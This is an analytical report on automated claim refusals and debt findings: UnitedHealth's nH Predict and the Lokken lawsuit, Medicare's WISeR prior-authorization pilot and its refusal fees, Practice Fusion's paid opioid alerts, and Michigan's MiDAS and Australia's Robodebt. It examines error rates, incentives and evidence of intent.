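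### Refusal rates before and after naviHealth

The majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reviewed more than 280,000 pages from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, covering 2018 to 2022, for its report *Refusal of Recovery* (2024). The report focuses on prior authorization for post-acute care, meaning care after a hospital stay.

UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for nursing-home admissions was nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019. Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026), give the 2022 rate as 12.6% in a letter to the company, so the 2019 rate was about 1.4%. They add that the rate more than doubled in the two years after UnitedHealth bought naviHealth. The report also described ways in which employees may have felt pressure to follow machine-generated recommendations.

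The timing suggests that naviHealth made a difference, but it doesn't show how much of that was due to nH Predict. naviHealth brought its own staff and training as well as its software, and the pandemic began in the middle of the period. The figures also count refusals to admit patients, whereas STAT mainly criticized ending stays early. UnitedHealth says that medical directors never relied on nH Predict to refuse admission, and that coordinators have not used it for any part of admission reviews since May 2023. That wording implies that coordinators did use it in those reviews before then. The change came two months after STAT's first story.

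The report has clearer evidence about a different tool. In early 2021 UnitedHealthcare tested an "HCE Auto Authorization Model" (HCE stands for Healthcare Economics). Minutes of an internal meeting recorded faster handling and "an increase in adverse determination rate", and a month later the committee tentatively approved the model. So the company knew about the increase in refusals when it moved ahead. But the minutes attributed the increase to the model finding evidence against coverage that the first review had missed. If that is right, the additional refusals were correct. An independent review of those cases could have tested the explanation.

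A June 2026 report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, has newer figures for 19 insurers. The insurers refused 12% of requests for nursing-home admission in June 2024. naviHealth handled half of the requests and refused 14% of those, compared with 11% when insurers reviewed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. UnitedHealthcare's rate was 12.9%, slightly above its 2022 level.

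If UnitedHealth is right about May 2023, nH Predict had no direct part in any of these refusals. Another comparison weakens the case for blaming the software alone. According to the senators' letter, UnitedHealthcare refused 66% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation hospitals, while 16 smaller insurers refused an average of 41%. naviHealth says it doesn't use nH Predict for those hospitals, so UnitedHealthcare can evidently refuse far more requests than other insurers without it.

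STAT also reported secret rules that kept some patients, including people with cognitive impairment, from getting rehabilitation at all. The inspector general found that insurers and their contractors refused 40% of requests from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% of requests from other patients. This difference fits STAT's report but doesn't confirm it, because long-term residents may need and already receive different care from other patients.

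None of these figures covers stays that an insurer ended early, where nH Predict matters most. The senators asked UnitedHealthcare how many notices ending coverage it had issued since 2023, how long patients had stayed when they received one, how many appealed and won, and how many of those patients soon received another notice. Medicare's regulator proposed broader reporting requirements in December 2024 but left them out of the final rule in April 2025.

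### What a 90% overturn rate can show

The lawsuit over UnitedHealth's nH Predict alleges that patients win about 90% of appeals and that only 0.2% of policyholders appeal. The 90% figure is the best-known number about the software, and *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) responds to viral posts that treated it as the software's error rate.

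At those rates, patients appeal 20 of every 10,000 refusals and win 18 of those appeals. If every appeal reaches the right answer, 18 refusals were wrong, 2 were right, and nobody has checked the other 9,980. The share of all refusals that were wrong could therefore be anywhere from 0.18%, if every unchecked refusal was right, to 99.98%, if every one was wrong.

More generally, suppose patients appeal a share *a* of refusals and win a share *r* of those appeals. The share of all refusals that were wrongful then lies between *a* × *r* and 1 − *a* × (1 − *r*). The distance between these limits is 1 − *a*, which doesn't depend on the overturn rate, *r*.

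| Refusals | Appealed | Reversed on appeal | Lowest possible share wrong | Highest possible share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lawsuit's figures | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% |
| All Medicare Advantage prior authorization, 2024 (KFF) | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| Nursing-home admissions, June 2024 (HHS OIG) | 18% | 95% | 17.1% | 99.1% |

The 0.2% looks too low for Medicare Advantage. It is much closer to the rate in HealthCare.gov plans, where members appealed about 0.3% of denials in 2024. The inspector general's figures are more informative because they imply that at least a sixth of the admissions refused were refused wrongly. UnitedHealthcare's overturn rate on these appeals was 99.7%.

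The minimum would be lower if some of these reversals came only after new paperwork was submitted. Even so, the inspector general concluded that insurers had initially denied some patients medically necessary care.

Appeals data can't show whether the unappealed refusals were mostly right. People with strong cases have more reason to appeal, but appealing also takes energy and usually help, so a confused patient with no family nearby may have an excellent case and never appeal.

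Reviewing a random sample of all refusals would narrow the range. Independent doctors would read each patient's file as it stood on the day of the refusal, without knowing the forecast or whether anyone had appealed. With 400 files, the margin of error would be at most about 5 percentage points either way. For nH Predict, the sample should consist of decisions to end stays, and the doctors should also check what happened to the patients afterwards, including any falls or returns to hospital. A full audit would also sample approvals, to count those that should have been refused.

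The inspector general did a similar review of Medicare Advantage as a whole. Expert reviewers judged 13% of prior authorization refusals to be errors, according to the American Physical Therapy Association (APTA, 2022). This is far below the 80.7% of appeals that succeeded in 2024. The years differ, but the gap shows that treating an overturn rate as an error rate can be misleading. Even 13% of refusals is a lot of people when insurers make tens of millions of decisions a year.

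### The Lokken lawsuit

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth Group, UnitedHealthcare and naviHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023 (*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*). They allege that the companies used nH Predict in place of doctors to refuse care, and that employees who departed from its predictions faced discipline.

UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) admits some of the background but denies any liability. Lokken entered the hospital in May 2022, and his records show a fractured leg and ankle. He was receiving physical therapy in early July. His representatives appealed after the refusal, and his plan did not cover the services he received from then on.

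On 13 February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims and parts of the other two. The federal Medicare Act overrides most state law on Medicare Advantage plans, and the dismissed claims would have required him to decide matters the Act reserves for the federal system, such as whether patients were entitled to more care. He kept the claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith because they depend on UnitedHealth's own documents. Its plan booklet, the Evidence of Coverage, says that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make the decisions, and a court can determine whether that was true without interpreting Medicare's rules. In June 2025 Tunheim declined to reconsider and confirmed that the contract claims cover only breaches of the booklet's terms.

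As a result, the outcome could depend on whether software or doctors made the decisions, even if many of the refusals were medically wrong. The patients would not have to prove that any were, so the lawsuit is unlikely to produce a finding on nH Predict's error rate.

UnitedHealth then tried to limit the evidence, at least in a first stage, to whether nH Predict had replaced doctors. Magistrate Judge Elkins (2025) refused in *Order*. Her *Order* of 9 March 2026 (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota) set out what the company must hand over.

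| Subject | UnitedHealth must hand over | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The software | Documents on how nH Predict works, its goals and expected benefits, and any aim of replacing doctors' decisions; the developers' names | The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind it |
| Money | Documents on buying naviHealth to deal with post-acute claims, and on projected savings | General figures on value, revenue and profit |
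| Staff | Evaluation, pay and discipline records of care coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | The same records for other naviHealth employees |
| Oversight | The internal AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict; government investigations of AI in post-acute claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
| Claims handling | Policies and training for nursing-home claims since January 2017 | Policies for rehabilitation and long-term acute care hospitals |

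The company must also identify the doctors and coordinators who helped decide to end coverage for 300 potential class members. UnitedHealth had objected to producing anything from before July 2019, when it began using nH Predict. Elkins disagreed because a change in the company's practices then could be circumstantial evidence of a breach. The older records allow a before-and-after comparison, which outsiders have never been able to make for EviCore's dial. She gave UnitedHealth 21 days and later extended the deadline (Elkins, 2026, *Order Granting Defendants’ Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time*).

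The latest dispute is about damages. The patients say they paid premiums for a plan in which doctors would make the decisions, and that a plan in which nH Predict made them was worth less. This theory suits a class action because it measures the loss by the price of the plan, so nobody has to work out how many more days each patient needed. UnitedHealth wants to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator. The Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) objected that the company had known about the theory for years. It also cited an earlier Minnesota case in which the doctrine did not protect an insurer that had not disclosed the disputed practice to the regulator. It may therefore become important what UnitedHealth told Medicare about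 its claims reviews.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) of 1 September records that Elkins let UnitedHealth add the defence, and the company did so three days later. She hasn't decided whether the defence is valid, and the court has not yet certified a class. Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to request certification and set December 2027 as the date to be ready for trial. In September she postponed the patients' expert disclosures by a month, to 14 October, and told both sides to propose other new dates, so the certification deadline may have moved too.

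### Set, kept or unchecked?

The public record best supports *kept*, more strongly for refused admissions than for shortened stays. UnitedHealthcare reversed almost every admission refusal that patients appealed, which was a clear warning that something was wrong with its first decisions. Yet its refusal rate was no lower in June 2024 than in 2022. For shortened stays, the evidence is STAT's report that employees objected internally and that doctors still deferred to the algorithm. naviHealth also tightened the target from 3% to 1%, although published accounts don't make the order of these events clear.

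The target is also the best evidence for *set*, because someone must have chosen it. But a 1% target doesn't show what that person expected to happen to patients. Managers might have believed the forecasts were accurate and wanted consistent care. To prove *set*, the patients would need something like a memo in which someone estimated the savings from the tighter target and acknowledged that some people would lose care they needed. The documents on naviHealth's purchase and projected savings are a good place to look.

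The AI Review Board's records could settle whether UnitedHealth *kept* a known fault, if they show that complaints about early discharges reached the board and how it responded. Staff evaluations would show whether managers applied the 1% target to individuals. If nobody ever compared the predicted dates with what happened to patients after they left, errors that cut stays short may have gone *unchecked*, at least until the first complaints arrived.

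An outside expert would need the data behind nH Predict to find out whether its forecasts were too short, and Elkins allowed UnitedHealth to withhold that data. But the company has offered a sample of class members' files. If the sample is random, independent doctors could use it to estimate how many stays ended too soon, though the remaining contract claims don't require either side to request such an estimate.

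## Payment tied to the answer: Medicare's WISeR pilot and Practice Fusion's opioid alerts

The patients suing UnitedHealth need its internal documents to find out whether potential savings influenced its refusals. For Medicare's WISeR pilot, however, the government has published the formula by which private companies earn a fee for turning down treatment. In an older case, the health-records company Practice Fusion took nearly $1 million from an opioid maker for an alert meant to increase prescriptions. Each company stood to gain if medical decisions moved in one direction, but that alone does not show that the decisions were wrong.

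### How a refusal earns a fee

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required prior authorization. Regional contractors review a small share of claims. According to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) pays these contractors for what the reviews cost, so a refusal earns them no more than an approval. Medicare also uses recovery auditors, whose contingency fees depend on the overpayments they recover. They review only bills Medicare has already paid, so their mistakes can cost a hospital money but come too late to stop a patient's treatment.

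WISeR (the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model) uses a contingency fee for reviews done before treatment. It began on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and CMS plans to run it until the end of 2031. In each state, one technology company uses AI to help review requests for selected treatments, such as steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026) reports that about 207,500 people in those states had at least one of these treatments under traditional Medicare in 2024.

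A doctor can ask for approval first, or treat the patient and let the company review the bill before Medicare pays. If the doctor asks first, only a refusal can earn the company anything. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) gives the calculation:

1. CMS starts with a regional benchmark, normally the average amount that Medicare paid in that state over the previous 12 months for a visit that included the treatment. It uses current prices and leaves out the patient's share.
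2. It takes off a discount equal to the percentage of claims for that treatment that Medicare refused as medically unnecessary in the state in 2025. Medicare was already saving that money without WISeR.
3. It multiplies the result by 25%.
4. It multiplies again by 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on the company's quality score for the quarter.

KFF puts the average Medicare payment for a nerve stimulator visit in 2024 at $17,200. If we use that figure as the benchmark for a refused request and assume a hypothetical 10% discount, the amount falls to $15,480. A company paid a quarter of that would receive $3,870, or $3,483 if it had the lowest quality score.

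Whether the company keeps the fee depends on what the doctor does next.

| After the request | Company's fee |
|---|---|
| The company approves it | $0 |
| The company refuses it and the doctor gives up | $3,870 |
| The doctor resubmits within 120 days and the company refuses again | $3,870, paid once |
| The doctor resubmits within 120 days and the company approves | $0 |
| The doctor treats the patient anyway, Medicare refuses the bill, and an appeal succeeds | $0, or CMS takes back the $3,870 |

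CMS waits at least 120 days after the end of a quarter before settling the fees, so it can exclude refusals the company has since reversed. It may pay half the expected total earlier.

Some wrongful refusals could still earn a fee under these rules. A request that arrives after the 120 days counts as new, so the first refusal appears to remain payable even if the later request succeeds. Companies may also refuse requests for technical errors, and the guide doesn't exclude these refusals from payment as long as the request included a few basic details, such as the patient's Medicare number. A formal appeal is possible only after someone has provided the treatment and Medicare has refused the bill, so the doctor or patient has to risk a lot of money before they can appeal over a $17,200 implant.

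### Whether the safeguards outweigh the fee

CMS argues in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* that the model's design discourages wrongful refusals. A licensed clinician must review every refusal. Doctors can resubmit as often as they like and ask to speak to a reviewer. The company bears the cost of each new review but earns at most one fee per patient for a given treatment, so CMS says it has a reason to decide correctly the first time. CMS also audits decisions and counts the results in the quality score.

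The cost of repeat reviews discourages only the refusals that doctors will fight. Suppose the stimulator request was valid and a second review would cost the company $100. If doctors get nine in ten wrongful refusals reversed, a wrongful refusal still earns the company 0.1 × $3,870 − 0.9 × $100 = $297 on average. The company stops gaining only if more than about 97% are reversed, so reversals alone are a weak deterrent, as they are in ordinary insurance appeals.

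The penalty for a low quality score is small. A company that scores 85 out of 100 receives the same fees as one that scores 100. A company in the lowest band, below 60, loses 10% of its fees for the quarter. If it had 1,000 paid refusals of equal value, it could make up that loss with another 112 that nobody overturned.

CMS can also withhold payment altogether or remove a company from the pilot, and losing several years of fees would matter much more than a 10% cut. How well these penalties deter wrongful refusals depends on how many decisions CMS checks and how bad the results must be before it acts. Companies also have reputations and other customers to protect, which the $297 figure doesn't include.

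Another safeguard exempts reliable doctors from review. A doctor qualifies by making at least ten requests in an assessment period and having at least 90% approved, so two refusals out of ten are enough to disqualify them. But the company earns nothing from exempt doctors, and its decisions determine who qualifies. The company may have little temptation to refuse requests just to keep doctors under review, because doctors who nearly always meet the rules are expensive to review and give it few valid reasons to refuse.

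The American Medical Association warned CMS about the fee in July 2025, before the pilot began. Its letter, which GAO quotes, described a "clear risk" that companies paid for refusals would refuse necessary care to save money. GAO concluded that the fee and the new technology could affect which claims Medicare approves, but noted that clinician review is required and said the effects were still unclear.

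### The argument about waste

Doctors have the opposite financial incentive, because traditional Medicare pays for each service and a doctor earns more by doing more. Yaver (2026) acknowledges this argument in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, which criticizes the pilot. CMS says in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* that some doctors provide expensive treatments to people who may not benefit, and that needless procedures can cause pain, bleeding and infection. For the pilot, the agency chose treatments that already had public coverage rules and excluded emergency care.

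WISeR leaves those coverage rules unchanged, so a sharp rise in refusals could be correct. GAO cites a 2016 finding that fewer than 1% of Medicare claims underwent manual review. If doctors had been billing for treatments that never met the rules, an honest reviewer would refuse many of them, and a high refusal rate would mean the old system had missed many improper claims.

The best evidence of waste concerns skin substitutes. KFF found that Medicare's spending on them rose from about $510 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024, when they accounted for 83% of spending on the selected treatments. But the average price rose 820%, while use grew 84%. Prior authorization can reduce use but has no direct effect on prices. On the day WISeR began, CMS also introduced a national flat rate for most skin substitutes, set at less than a tenth of the 2024 average price. CMS expects this rate to cut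 spending on them by nearly 90%.

The price cut also shrinks the fee for refusing a skin substitute, because the benchmark uses current prices. Most of the patients WISeR affects need treatments other than skin substitutes. Nationally, 86% of people who had one of the selected treatments in 2024 had an orthopaedic pain treatment, and spending on the selected treatments other than skin substitutes had risen only 6.6% in five years. Those treatments may also involve plenty of waste, but the dramatic growth in spending isn't evidence of it.

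### Refusals, delays and fewer treatments

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for records about WISeR in March 2026. In September, Cohen (2026) published about 1,000 pages of them in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*. EFF reports that two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, refused more requests than it approved.

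AASM, an association of sleep-medicine specialists, repeats figures for Texas that EFF's legal complaint cited from a *Washington Post* analysis. The company there approved 62% of requests at first and 84% after human review, compared with 92% in Medicare Advantage nationally. On those numbers, 22 of every 38 requests initially refused, or 58%, were later approved. It is unclear what "after human review" means, since a clinician is supposed to review every refusal before the company issues it. It may refer to a second review after doctors resubmitted their requests.

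The comparison with Medicare Advantage is unfair to WISeR because WISeR covers only treatments that CMS already suspected were overused. WISeR's final refusal rate in Texas, 16%, is also not far above the rate of at least one in eight that KFF found for standard requests across three insurance markets in 2025.

Evidence of delay is stronger. CMS expects a decision within three days, but EFF found a request that had waited 83 days. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes warning letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, and Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no letters. CMS told Virtix, in Washington, that its "denial patterns" raised questions. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to be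 finished in about two weeks.

Genzeon said it took full responsibility for its backlog. Zyter blamed technical problems and a late start, but said these had not affected its clinical reviews. Doctors and patients who spoke to Tahir for *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026) called the trial "horrendous".

The delays seem to result more from a rushed launch than from the fee, since a company earns nothing while a request is waiting. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company assigned to Ohio, told CMS that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was. That plan would have produced mistaken approvals, which earn Innovaccer nothing. Whatever the cause of the delays, doctors complained to CMS of patients left in severe pain.

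The pilot also seems to have reduced treatment quickly. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) summarizes a study of health records by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett. In the first half of 2026, patients in the six pilot states had 15% fewer steroid injections than the researchers expected from trends in other states, and nearly 20% fewer of the other selected treatments. The gap narrowed after the first three months.

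Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, adds that treatments outside the pilot showed no significant change, which makes it more likely that WISeR caused the drop. He also notes that the records weren't limited to Medicare patients, so the effect on people subject to WISeR may be larger. But Neprash says the researchers can't yet tell whether the missing care was "wasteful or necessary". The drop also can't be credited entirely to refusals, because some doctors may have stopped requesting approval, as they did for heart scans in Vermont. The companies earn no fee when doctors don't submit a request.

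**None of these figures can yet show whether the errors are one-sided.** The public records count refusals, but nobody has published a check of how many refusals or approvals were wrong. CMS has contracts for evaluating and monitoring the pilot, and EFF has obtained copies, but no official evaluation or appeal figures appear to be public. Even counting the refusals that stood takes time, because doctors had until 28 July to resubmit requests from the first quarter, and appeals can take longer.

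CMS could test the effect of the fee. Medicare already required prior authorization for spinal stimulators in hospital outpatient departments, and the contractors who review those requests earn the same whether they approve or refuse. If WISeR companies in some states and those contractors in others handle requests for similar implants for similar patients, independent doctors could review a sample of both groups' decisions without knowing who made them. If the WISeR companies wrongly refused more requests but didn't wrongly approve fewer, that would suggest a problem with the fee, the software or the training. Comparing the six companies, which have the same fee but different software and staff, would help to separate these causes.

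Some members of Congress have tried to stop the pilot without waiting for such evidence. In May 2026, GAO decided that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before starting it. The health department had argued that its notice was only guidance and did not change what Medicare covers. Senator Ron Wyden then tried to repeal WISeR, but on 16 July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up his resolution, with the vote split along party lines according to *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026). The Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had also opposed the pilot, approving a spending bill in June that would have cut off its funding. That bill stalled, and the temporary spending law that kept WISeR running expires on 11 December 2026.

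According to EFF, a CMS planning document from June 2025 lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances among possible additions to WISeR. A wrongful refusal or a long wait for these could do much more harm than one for back pain treatment.

### Practice Fusion's paid alerts

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, made software that doctors used to keep patients' records. The software also displayed clinical decision support alerts, which are prompts that appear while a doctor is dealing with a patient. Doctors could ignore them. The company invited drug makers to sponsor alerts, and in 2020 it agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations.

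The Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* describes how Practice Fusion asked an unnamed opioid maker for nearly $1 million to create a pain alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The drug maker's marketing department paid for the alert and had a say in its design. Practice Fusion advertised the deal as a good return on investment because doctors would prescribe more.

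Only part of the department's account rests on an admission:

| Conduct | Status |
|---|---|
| Practice Fusion asked for and took kickbacks from the opioid maker in return for using its software to influence prescribing | Admitted |
| The opioid maker's marketing staff paid for the alert and helped design it | Set out in the criminal charges that accompanied the admission |
| Practice Fusion made similar deals for 13 other alerts | Alleged |
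| Drug makers chose the medical guidelines behind alerts and the criteria for showing them, and sometimes wrote the text | Alleged |
| Practice Fusion misled the body that certified its software about what the software could do | Alleged |

Prosecutors charged the company with two felonies but deferred the prosecution on the condition that it pay a fine of about $25.4 million, give up the nearly $1 million, and cooperate. The civil settlements, worth about $118.6 million, covered the kickbacks and the certification claims and included no finding of liability.

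The criminal penalty was large compared with the bribe. A company that keeps $1 million if it isn't caught, but returns the money and pays $25.4 million if it is, loses money on average once the chance of being caught exceeds about 4%. A WISeR company whose refusal is overturned on appeal only returns its fee. An honest mistake doesn't deserve a criminal fine, but with so small a penalty, appeals provide little of WISeR's deterrent.

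The agreement also required Practice Fusion to publish documents about its conduct and to hire an independent organization that must approve any sponsored alert before doctors see it. Reviewers can then examine the criteria and wording before they affect anyone, whereas CMS's audits of WISeR look at decisions that companies have already made. EFF says little is known about the AI behind those decisions.

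### What payment terms can prove

The error rates of Practice Fusion's alerts and WISeR's refusals are both unknown. The department did not say how many of the alerts gave bad advice or how many patients were harmed. It reported that doctors wrote "numerous prescriptions" after seeing sponsored alerts between 2014 and 2019, but some of those patients may have needed the drugs, and some doctors would have prescribed them anyway.

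The two cases differ in the evidence of purpose. Practice Fusion admitted taking money to influence prescribing, and its sales pitch linked the alert to extra sales. That is close to the strongest possible proof that a company deliberately set the direction of a system's influence, even without a count of the errors that followed. CMS says it wants to prevent treatment that fails Medicare's existing rules, and a company in the WISeR pilot can earn its fee by refusing only requests for such treatment. The payment formula gives the companies a motive for wrongful refusals but doesn't show that any of them acted on it.

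Because CMS disclosed the fee, doctors' groups and GAO could criticize it before anyone knew the results. By contrast, the terms of EviCore's savings contracts came out through reporters, and Practice Fusion's terms came out through a criminal investigation. Disclosure doesn't weaken the incentive, but it helps auditors know which mistakes to look for, and CMS would find it harder to claim ignorance if those mistakes turn up.

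The Practice Fusion case also suggests that human review may offer limited protection. A drug maker paid nearly $1 million for a prompt that doctors could ignore, because it expected the prompt to change what they prescribed. It may have overestimated the effect, but with money at stake it had reason to estimate carefully. A clinician who reviews a WISeR refusal may also see a software recommendation, and her employer earns nothing if she disagrees with it. CMS could measure the recommendation's influence by having some clinicians decide the same cases without seeing it.

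## Automated debts and fraud findings: Michigan's MiDAS and Australia's Robodebt

Under WISeR, a clinician must review every refusal. Michigan's unemployment agency and Australia's welfare department, by contrast, ran systems that could accuse people of owing money before any employee had looked at the case. Both systems followed fixed rules that people had written and did not learn from data. They are among the best-documented examples of one-sided error because Michigan later rechecked its findings and Australian investigators obtained internal documents.

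### How MiDAS treated silence as fraud

Michigan introduced its $47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The system compared people's unemployment benefit claims with other records, such as wages that employers had reported. If the two conflicted, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, and if the claimant didn't answer, it could record a finding of fraud. Until August 2015, it issued many of these findings without any employee making a judgement.

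A mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as an employer's mistake about dates, and someone who stopped claiming long ago may never see the questionnaire. Even a real overpayment isn't fraud unless the claimant meant to deceive. MiDAS therefore inferred dishonesty from a lack of reply. It also searched old claims, and a state lawyer told a court that it had gone back another six years, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system*.

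People found to have committed fraud had to repay the benefit plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, so a $2,000 claim could become a $10,000 debt. Government Technology reports that the state garnished people's wages and seized their tax refunds. An insurer that wrongly refuses a claim saves at most the value of the claim, whereas Michigan could collect up to five times the disputed benefit.

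The penalties went into a fund that state legislators used to help balance the budget, according to Boing Boing (2016). David Blanchard, a lawyer for some of the accused, called this "balancing the books on the backs of Michigan's poorest and jobless" in a Guardian article copied by the AI Incident Database. The state clearly gained. But legislators spent the money in 2016, after the fully automated findings had stopped, so their spending is weak evidence of why officials designed MiDAS as they did.

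### What Michigan found when it checked

The best-known figure about MiDAS, that it was wrong 93% of the time, comes from a first review that covered fewer than half of the cases the system had flagged. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) puts the number of flagged cases at 53,633, and Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives the numbers behind the 93% figure. The agency finished a fuller review in August 2017, and MIRS News Service reported separate results for findings that MiDAS made alone and those that also involved an investigator.

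| Review | Findings checked | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First review, 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Full review: MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Full review: MiDAS, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Full review: total | 62,784 | 70% |

The first batch was evidently not typical. In May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* put the reversal rate for cases reviewed that year at only 47.5%. Still, the final reversal rate for fully automated findings was 85%, which is terrible.

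The full review covered people who had not appealed, whose cases an overturn rate doesn't measure. Among people who did appeal, the state auditor found that only 8% of fraud findings were upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Michigan's appeals therefore gave a fair idea of how bad the other findings were, unlike appeals in Medicare Advantage.

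Involving a person was a poor guarantee of accuracy, since 44% of the findings that investigators handled were also wrong. Nor does that figure prove that investigators halved the error rate, because the cases that reached them may have been different from the start.

Associated Press (2017) reported that Michigan was refunding $20.8 million and had dropped criminal charges against 186 people. The refunds average only about $470 per reversed case, which is a poor measure of the harm to someone who had lost wages or faced prosecution.

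### The Michigan lawsuits and the warnings

Claimants sued the agency in 2015 in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. An appeals court dismissed the case in 2017 as filed too late, but the Michigan Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in 2019, according to Gongwer. The claimants argued that the agency had violated their right to due process, meaning fair treatment before the state takes someone's property. In its 2022 *Bauserman* decision, the Michigan Supreme Court let them seek money for that violation. The ACLU of Michigan's *State Constitutional Violations by Unemployment Agency* explains that the ruling allows such claims against the state in most circumstances. Michigan agreed to settle for $20 million in October 2022, so the case never produced a trial verdict on why MiDAS went wrong.

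Someone must have *set* the rule that let MiDAS treat silence as fraud, but no public document shows that they expected false findings or wanted the penalties. State officials refused to explain the errors and would neither confirm nor deny that the agency had trouble transferring data from its 30-year-old computer system. Government Technology found records showing that officials should have known about the data problem by August 2014. This leaves open whether the error went *unchecked* or the agency knew about it and *kept* it.

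The evidence that the agency *kept* its mistakes is stronger for the findings it had already issued. It began requiring employees to review new findings in 2015, but left tens of thousands of old ones in place until members of Congress and federal officials pressed for a review. The auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused. As a result, some could not appeal in time, and the agency lost one way of learning about its mistakes.

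### How averaging created a debt

Claimants in a separate federal lawsuit alleged that MiDAS had spread people's wages evenly over three-month periods, which made honest reports of weeks without work look false. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019, did the same over periods as long as a year.

Australia bases welfare benefits on what a person earns each fortnight. The Department of Human Services compared the earnings recipients reported each fortnight with employers' figures from the tax office, which gave a total for a longer period. If a recipient did not explain a mismatch, the system divided the employer's total evenly across the fortnights in that period and looked for overpayments. The overview of a later Royal Commission, a public inquiry with legal powers, describes the process in detail (Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023).

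Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, then earns nothing and claims a benefit in the second half. To keep the sums simple, suppose the benefit is $550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above $150 in that fortnight.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $2,000 | $0 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $550 |
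| Income after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | None claimed | $125 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | $425 |

Although she reported everything correctly and owes nothing, her total apparent debt is 13 × $425 = $5,525. Robodebt could add a 10% penalty, bringing it to $6,077.50.

For someone like her, the error can only favour the government. Averaging moves income from fortnights when she claimed nothing, and so had no benefit to adjust, to fortnights when she received a benefit. It would have been accurate if she had earned $1,000 every fortnight, or if her employer had reported the exact dates she worked and the system had used them.

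People who claim benefits are especially likely to have uneven earnings, since many claim because their work has stopped. In *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation, social policy researcher Peter Whiteford gives the example of students, whose academic year doesn't coincide with the tax year.

### How the burden of proof moved

For years before Robodebt, Human Services matched tax data with benefit records and treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They contacted the recipient and, if that didn't resolve the matter, required the employer to provide detailed pay records. Under Robodebt, the department planned to examine 866,857 mismatches from three tax years, and recipients had to disprove the debts themselves.

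Some people had to account for earnings from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or would not help. The department sent letters to old addresses, and to push people online, it left out the phone number of the team handling the debts. Replying was also risky, because some people confirmed that their annual income was correct without being warned that the system would then average it.

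A government can reasonably ask people about their own earnings, since they often know more about them than anyone else, but Robodebt raised debts against people who didn't answer. Silence is evidence of a debt only if people who owe money are less likely to reply than people who don't. Suppose the department writes to 1,000 people, of whom 200 were overpaid, and 60% of each group never reply. If it charges everyone who stays silent, it will raise 600 debts, 480 of them against people who owe nothing.

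The 60% figure is realistic, since only about 40% of people made contact in the 2015 trials. Officials could therefore have expected averaging to decide most cases. By 27 January 2017, the online scheme had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those it had processed.

Moving the burden of proof to recipients also gave them the work of finding evidence. The department could legally compel an employer to hand over pay records, while a former employee could only ask. But investigating took staff time, and the expected savings depended on avoiding it. The department's estimate of those savings left out the hours recipients would spend searching for old payslips. Some legal systems give computer evidence a similar advantage by presuming that the computer worked properly.

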